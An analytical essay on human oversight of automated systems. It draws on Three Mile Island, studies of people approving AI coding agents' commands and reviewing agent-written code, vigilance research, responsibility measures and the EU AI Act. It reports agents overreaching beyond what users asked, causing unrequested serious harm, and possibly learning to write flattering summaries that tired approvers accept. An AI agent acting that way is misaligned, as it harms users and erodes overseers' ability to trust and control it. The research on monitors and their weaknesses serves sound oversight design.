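According to the President's Commission, the simulator the crew trained on could not show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell, as the crew saw happen that morning. Every exercise was therefore consistent with the rule that the two move together, and more hours on the same simulator would probably have made the crew trust that rule even more. The reactor had already shut down many times, so the crew also had experience of things going wrong.

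Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses. Trainers can still use faults that they understand but the trainees have never met. Bainbridge also finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. An assessor should therefore ask how often operators practise on faults that nobody has named in advance, because a certificate of compliance doesn't show this.

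### Approving what AI agents do

Coding agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and many ask permission before each risky step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's agent, approve 97% of these requests.

That figure alone is weak evidence of how good the oversight is. If 98% of the proposed commands are safe, a perfect supervisor would approve 98% of them. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but someone can reject a safe plan because they want something else.

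A planted test is more informative. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. (Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.) The company also gave the same commands to a classifier, a program that decides automatically whether to block an action. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
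|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Using both would have caught only 89.6%. Testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people as well.

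Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop may come from differences between testers who had long sessions and those who had short ones.

These results are striking, but Anthropic was comparing people with its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. Judging the classifier also requires considering how often it blocks safe commands, along with its 89% result. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

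The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own settings, so the two sets of sessions may have involved different work.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and intervene when needed.

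That may be right, but interruptions are a poor measure of safety. Users most often interrupted to add missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and in another 17% they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody counted the times a user should have interrupted and didn't. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those who trusted the agent from the start.

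Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar requests, sometimes because of deadlines. An approval may therefore reflect habit more than trust, which matters if developers use approvals to train agents or set future permissions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent could learn to write confident, simplified summaries because tired people approve them, though they do not show that this has happened.

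### Reviewing the code that agents write

A reviewer usually reads a programmer's proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer's load about doubled.

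| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but developers reverse a change only when somebody notices a problem. He and colleagues caution that the measure misses other defects and code that is hard to maintain. The earlier reviews may have caught little, in which case the company lost less than the table suggests.

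*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people at 224 organisations reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of reviewers' reviews. Over the same months, approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

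Yu and colleagues think habit is the likeliest explanation, but they didn't measure the code's quality. If the agents improved, reviewers were right to approve more. The drop in comments is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because reviewers have to explain what is wrong only when they reject a change. Reviewers also still approved only 37% of the time.

### Countermeasures and their costs

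Planted tests have some of the best support, partly because they measure the problem as well as treating it. At many airports, software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners afterwards whether they spotted the weapons. In experiments that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005, people searching similar images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in 100 did.

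In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues traced these misses to a change of threshold. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, though they can still tell targets from harmless objects as well as when targets are common. Several attempts to correct this failed, but a short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback lowered their threshold for a while. With a lower threshold, airport screeners also have to open more harmless bags.

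A supervisor who sees only one planted test a week gets 52 a year. If they catch 80% of them, the margin of error on that rate is still about 11 percentage points either way. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse in performance reviews. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would then stop trusting it. Revealing each planted test as soon as the person has responded can avoid this.

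Practice with machine failures helps people check more. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who saw some wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis. The training reduced their complacency, but they still didn't check everything they should have. This training takes simulator time, and trainees may learn the wrong lesson if the simulator cannot show the relevant fault.

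Bainbridge suggested that operators keep up their skill by taking manual control for a short period in each shift. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people who took back a monitoring task for ten minutes noticed more of the automation's failures afterwards. This supports using manual work to maintain attention, but it doesn't show that a few minutes a day will preserve a skill for years. Manual work can also lower overall accuracy. If the machine is right 99% of the time and the person 95%, doing 5% of cases by hand lowers it by 0.2 percentage points. Where a single error could be disastrous, operators have to practice on a simulator instead.

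The evidence for limiting workload is old and fairly direct. When Mackworth's watchers alternated half an hour of work with half an hour of rest, their performance did not fall in the same way. However, someone else has to watch during the rest. Limiting volume also means that people review less or the organisation hires more reviewers. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

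Using AI to help review code may not reduce the human reviewers' workload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports no link between using AI reviewing and having less difficulty keeping up. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), software maintainers had 10% more pull requests after adopting an AI reviewer, and about 14% more comments to read on each.

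Supervisors who have to check everything may also stop trying to do it well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops were small and did not measure whether this caught more errors.

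Supervisors can record their own judgement before seeing the machine's answer, so that the answer doesn't influence it, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including this one. People followed wrong advice less often, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. In the 2025 diagnosis trial, clinicians who assessed the case before seeing the AI's opinion did no better than those who saw the opinion first.

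Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had all 192 participants record a guess before discussing a hard question with a chatbot. (Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.) The participants' first guesses were right 55% of the time and their final answers 71%, but the chatbot alone was right 75% of the time. Recording a guess first was not enough to make the pair better than the machine. Since everyone recorded one, the experiment doesn't show what that step added.

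Half the participants also read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. They did better on questions the chatbot got wrong, but not reliably better overall. In a second experiment, people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Telling supervisors to look things up is therefore not a dependable safeguard.

Fewer but weightier approvals are a popular idea for AI agents. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a tiring person about everything can be less safe than asking less often. Anthropic's figures can illustrate this. Suppose one action in 100 is dangerous, and a filter shows the supervisor only the ten riskiest, which include the dangerous one 90% of the time. A fresh supervisor who stops 17% of dangerous commands would stop

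0.90 × 0.17 ≈ 15%

compared with about 5% for someone late in a long session who has to approve everything. That is three times as many, but still very few. The supervisor might do better than this, because one request in ten would now be dangerous, and people in the baggage experiments missed fewer targets when targets were more common.

Approval requests also have to show people what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. All the reports describe problems, so they cannot show how often approval works. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and making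 mistakes easy to undo, but it leaves future studies to test whether this improves decisions.

One version of this approach, in which users write permission rules in advance, has already had disappointing results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some people decided whether to approve each action as it came up. Others first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

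The rules cut requests from 18 to about 11 but blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent writing them. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. When the agent then asked, they usually said yes, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

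## Responsibility, legal duties and learning from near misses

Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, another crew made the same mistake without serious consequences. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, lost the water supply to a steam generator. The water in the reactor's cooling loop warmed and expanded, and the relief valve opened and stayed open after the pressure had fallen. The water level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure dropped. The operators interfered with emergency injection, apparently because they trusted the pressurizer level.

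Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty at Davis-Besse that day, defends the later crew at Three Mile Island in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

Davis-Besse escaped serious damage for two reasons that had little to do with its safety systems. It was running at only 9% power, and the heat left in a reactor after a shutdown is roughly proportional to the power it had been running at. The crew also closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, compared with 2 hours and 22 minutes at Three Mile Island. The incident was therefore a near miss, meaning that it could have caused serious harm but did not.

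### Where the warnings stopped

Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated the incident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island described three warnings about this kind of accident and a related complaint about the control room.

| Who gave the warning | What it was about | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| An NRC official, January 1978 | Operators were likely to take the wrong action in such an accident | At the NRC, which did not notify utilities |
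| A Babcock & Wilcox engineer, February 1978 | At full power, the Davis-Besse incident could well have uncovered the core | At the company, which sent out no new instructions |
| An engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, by early 1978 | The pressurizer level can rise while the pressure falls | At Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety |
| An operator at Three Mile Island, after an incident in April 1978 | Problems with the control room | With the operator's superiors, who corrected nothing |

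The President's Commission calls this a lack of "closure". People often raised important safety issues and sometimes studied them in depth, but nobody carried them through to a decision or made sure that the lesson reached those who needed it. The Tennessee Valley Authority's analysis went to three bodies that could have acted on it, which shows that wider circulation alone would not have been enough. Somebody still had to decide whether the analysis was right, write an instruction and check that every crew had received it.

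Perrow's objection, that the important warning stands out from a large pile of reports only afterwards, has some force here. But a clerk could have picked out the Davis-Besse report without hindsight, because the operators had interfered with a safety system while the plant needed it. A rule requiring a written decision on every such event by a fixed date would probably have covered far fewer reports. Some would have been false leads, which cost money to investigate. But the President's Commission put the cost of the accident at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the plant could be repaired, and it never was, so the industry could have afforded to investigate many false leads.

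### The institutions created after 1979

In December 1979 the US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose staff evaluate plants, review training and circulate accounts of incidents among utilities. Nobody had circulated such accounts in 1978. The NRC set up an office to analyse operating experience. The NRC also keeps a numbered list of safety issues, and each issue stays open until the staff record a conclusion.

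The Davis-Besse plant was an early test of the new arrangements. On 9 June 1985 it was running at 90% power when it lost part of the water supply to its steam generators. The reactor shut down, and the plant then lost the rest of the supply. NRC (1985) describes several equipment faults and operator errors, and many actions that operators had to take outside the control room. The NRC's executive director sent a team to investigate under a new incident programme.

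That event raised the question of whether the technical adviser that plants had to provide after Three Mile Island should be in or near the control room, or on call. The NRC surveyed the country's plants about a year later and found only three without an adviser on shift. This counts as closure in the commission's sense, because someone checked the plants and recorded the answer. It doesn't show that the advisers helped, since an adviser who is present can still be misled by the same gauge as everyone else.

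The NRC also changed how it reviews new control rooms. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant at Three Mile Island, had never systematically evaluated how well the control room would work in a serious accident. The NRC's review guide, NUREG-0711, divides the work into 12 elements. The applicant has to study incidents at similar plants, decide which functions go to people and which to machines, analyse the resulting tasks, and identify the human actions that safety depends on. It bases the displays, procedures and training on that analysis. Crews then work through realistic events in a simulator of the finished control room, and the company running the plant keeps monitoring their performance after it opens.

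This covers most of the steps a designer of human oversight needs, in a sensible order, and the simulator tests examine people and equipment together. But the tests can cover only events that somebody thought of, and usually only a few crews take part. The tests would also miss any fault that the simulator cannot show, a limitation of the simulator the Three Mile Island crew trained on.

### Did the reforms make reactors safer?

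No US commercial reactor has melted down since 1979, but that is less conclusive than it sounds. The President's Commission's estimate implied about one such accident in the 400 reactor-years that US plants had run by 1979 (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). They have since run for more than 4,000. If the true rate had stayed at one accident per 400 reactor-years, the expected number since then would be about ten, and the chance of having none would be

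e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 22,000. Either the rate fell a long way or the estimate was too high.

Without that estimate, the evidence is much weaker. There has been one such accident in roughly 4,400 reactor-years. If the rate had never changed, the chance of that one accident falling in the first 400 would be 400/4,400, or about 9%. Even this figure overstates the evidence for the reforms, because the first period is defined as ending with the accident.

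Unplanned shutdowns happen often enough to measure a trend, and they became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s, but the decline is hard to explain. Training, procedures, displays and inspections all changed at every plant within a few years, so there are no unchanged plants to compare with. The plants were also getting older, and new plants tend to break down more. The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island had been in commercial service for three months when the accident happened. The US opened few reactors after the early 1990s, so the average plant was well past that early stage. Utilities also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing.

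A plant with few shutdowns can also have a serious undetected problem. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC had allowed the plant to postpone the inspection by several weeks.

The reforms probably did improve safety, because they corrected specific faults that had contributed to the accident. Nobody can tell from the national record how much they helped or which mattered most, so an organisation that copies them should measure their effect on its own crews.

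### When blame falls on the nearest person

The crew at Three Mile Island received much of the early blame. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the accident to explain a wider pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent. This protects the reputation of the system and of the people who designed and managed it.

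Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to what is left out when an account covers only their actions. In a 1999 documentary, the journalist Mike Gray said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps on. He is right about the pumps, but that statement alone leaves out the misleading valve lamp, the unsent instructions and the simulator.

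The crew had almost complete control over the injection pumps but lacked the knowledge to use it well. Elish's account covers this lack of knowledge as well as "limited control". A person can therefore end up in a moral crumple zone even with a working override, and giving them more authority would not prevent this.

Elish's opening example is closer to a real lack of control. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver behind the wheel. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, so the driver was not blameless. However, Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had assigned one person to watch for hours for something that rarely happened. Blaming the driver alone leaves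 those decisions unexamined.

### Measuring how much a person contributes

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish two meanings of responsibility. Role responsibility is the duty that an organisation assigns to someone. Causal responsibility is how much that person's own judgement affects what happens. An employer cannot just assign causal responsibility, because it depends on how good the machine is and how the person uses it.

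Their measure of causal responsibility uses entropy, written H, which is the amount of uncertainty about something in advance. Let Y be the machine's recommendation and X the person's decision. When the person makes the final decision,

responsibility = H(X given Y) / H(X)

This is the share of the uncertainty about the decision that remains once someone knows the machine's recommendation. It is 0 if the recommendation always settles the decision and 1 if the two are unrelated.

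Suppose a machine recommends "accept" and "reject" equally often, and a person follows 90% of each kind of recommendation. The person's decision has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, 0.47 bits remain, so the person's responsibility is 47%. This differs from the share of decisions that the person changed, which is 10%.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the measure on 60 students who played factory inspectors. They saw rectangles of varying height and had to reject the ones that probably came from a taller, defective batch. A coloured square showed an automatic system's verdict. In the condition with the widest gap between person and system, the person had a sensitivity (d′) of 1 and the system 2.3, so the system alone was right 87% of the time.

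Someone who used that system perfectly would have had a responsibility of 12%. The students' measured responsibility was 46%, because they kept departing from the system's verdict. Together, the students and the system had a sensitivity of 2.0, which was much higher than the students' alone but lower than the system's alone, so the students would have done better by following its verdict.

Even if an employer called such an inspector the final decision-maker and the inspector did the job perfectly, the inspector's own judgement would account for only about an eighth of the result. It would be unfair to hold that person fully answerable for a bad part. The students had the opposite problem. They contributed more than they should have and made the result worse, so a high score is not a goal in itself.

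The formula measures a person's independence from the machine, which is different from skill or fault. A person who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%, and one who always did the opposite of what it recommended would score zero. Douer and Meyer assume that conditions stay the same and that the person knows how good the machine is. The result is an average over many decisions, so it can help a designer compare two arrangements before anyone uses them, but a court could not use it to divide the blame for a single accident.

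### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used in hiring, credit decisions and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that supplies the system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, they must enable the people assigned to oversight to

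- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers it disproportionate. Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

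None of these duties applies yet. The first were due in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

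The article rightly names automation bias and requires a stop that leaves the system in a safe state, which is hard to do with reactor cooling. Its main weakness is that a supplier must help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias but does not have to show that they resist it. Awareness is not enough, since the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment knew exactly how accurate their AI was and still used it badly.

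### Can a duty to oversee do harm?

Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that these policies can make matters worse. In Green's account, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the checking that the policies require. Green argues that the policies also legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the human overseer instead of fixing or abandoning the algorithm.

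The first step is too strong as a general claim. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County did notice when a score was too low, but most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they were overruling. A policy that said "a human makes the final decision" would not have distinguished the two groups. The second step, about how institutions behave, is plausible wherever the law accepts an overseer's presence as proof of safety. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that badly designed oversight gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the power to do it.

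The main reply is that human review has purposes besides accuracy. A person refused a loan or a benefit may want to explain their circumstances, hear a reason and have someone reconsider. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal principle that the state must give people a fair hearing. *The right to human decision* (2026) lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed human review of important automated decisions, though often in ethics guidelines.

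Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* accepts that people can respond to new arguments in ways machines may not, but adds that human review tends to create more mistakes than it removes, even when the algorithm is simple. That is a fair warning about reviewing every case, but in an appeals system the people affected choose which cases are reviewed and can supply facts the machine never had.

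In an invented example, a machine refuses 1,000 applications, 900 of them correctly. A reviewer who checks all 1,000 improves accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a correct one. Now suppose the reviewer hears only appeals, which come from 60 of the 100 people wrongly refused and 40 of the 900 correctly refused. The machine was right in only 40% of these cases, so the reviewer improves accuracy if they are more than two-thirds as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a correct one. The same reviewer could therefore lower accuracy by checking every refusal but raise it by hearing only appeals.

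Appeals also fail to reveal some mistakes. In this example, forty people who were wrongly refused never complained, and they may be the ones with the least time or money. Nobody appeals against a mistake in their favour. An agency therefore needs to test its system whether or not it hears appeals.

Green's objection and the reply are compatible if the agency says what its human reviewers are for. It should then show that they catch errors, if that is their purpose, or that they read what the applicant sends and can change the decision, if their purpose is to give people a hearing. Reviewers with 15 seconds per case do not catch errors or give people a hearing.

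### The evidence an assessor should ask for

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Organisation charts and training certificates cannot show that, so an assessor should ask for records of what people and machines actually did.

| Evidence | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Scores for the person, the machine and the pair | Did all three face the same cases, and were the people those who do the job? |
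| Override logs | What share of overrides were right, for each kind of override? |
| Planted-test results | How many known errors did supervisors catch late in a shift? |
| Near-miss follow-up | Who decided what to do about each one, and when did the operators hear? |
| The overseer's time, information and authority | Could this person have stopped the last serious error? |

Logging has to be in place before anything goes wrong. Investigators learned a good deal about Three Mile Island from a recorder that the NRC did not require. Babcock & Wilcox had installed it temporarily during the plant's startup and never removed it.

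An assessor can check near-miss follow-up by tracing what happened after one incident from the past year. The file should record a decision, who made it and what changed as a result. The assessor should then ask the operators on the next shift what they now do differently. In 1978, the file on the Davis-Besse incident would have looked thorough, because the manufacturer and the regulator had each investigated, but the crew at Three Mile Island could not have said what they did differently as a result.

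Time is the easiest of the overseer's needs to verify. Someone who has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, without breaks. If a proper check takes five minutes, that person can check at most 96 decisions, and the organisation should choose which 96 instead of recording 400 approvals.

Information means evidence that does not come from the machine under review. The assessor can ask to see the overseer's screen and identify anything on it that would look different if the machine were wrong.

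Authority is harder to document, because a job description may grant a power that nobody dares to use. The best proof is a record of a time the named overseer stopped the system and what happened to the overseer afterwards. If the overseer has never stopped it, the assessor can ask for an unannounced drill when stopping is safe, and measure the time from the start of the drill until the system stops.
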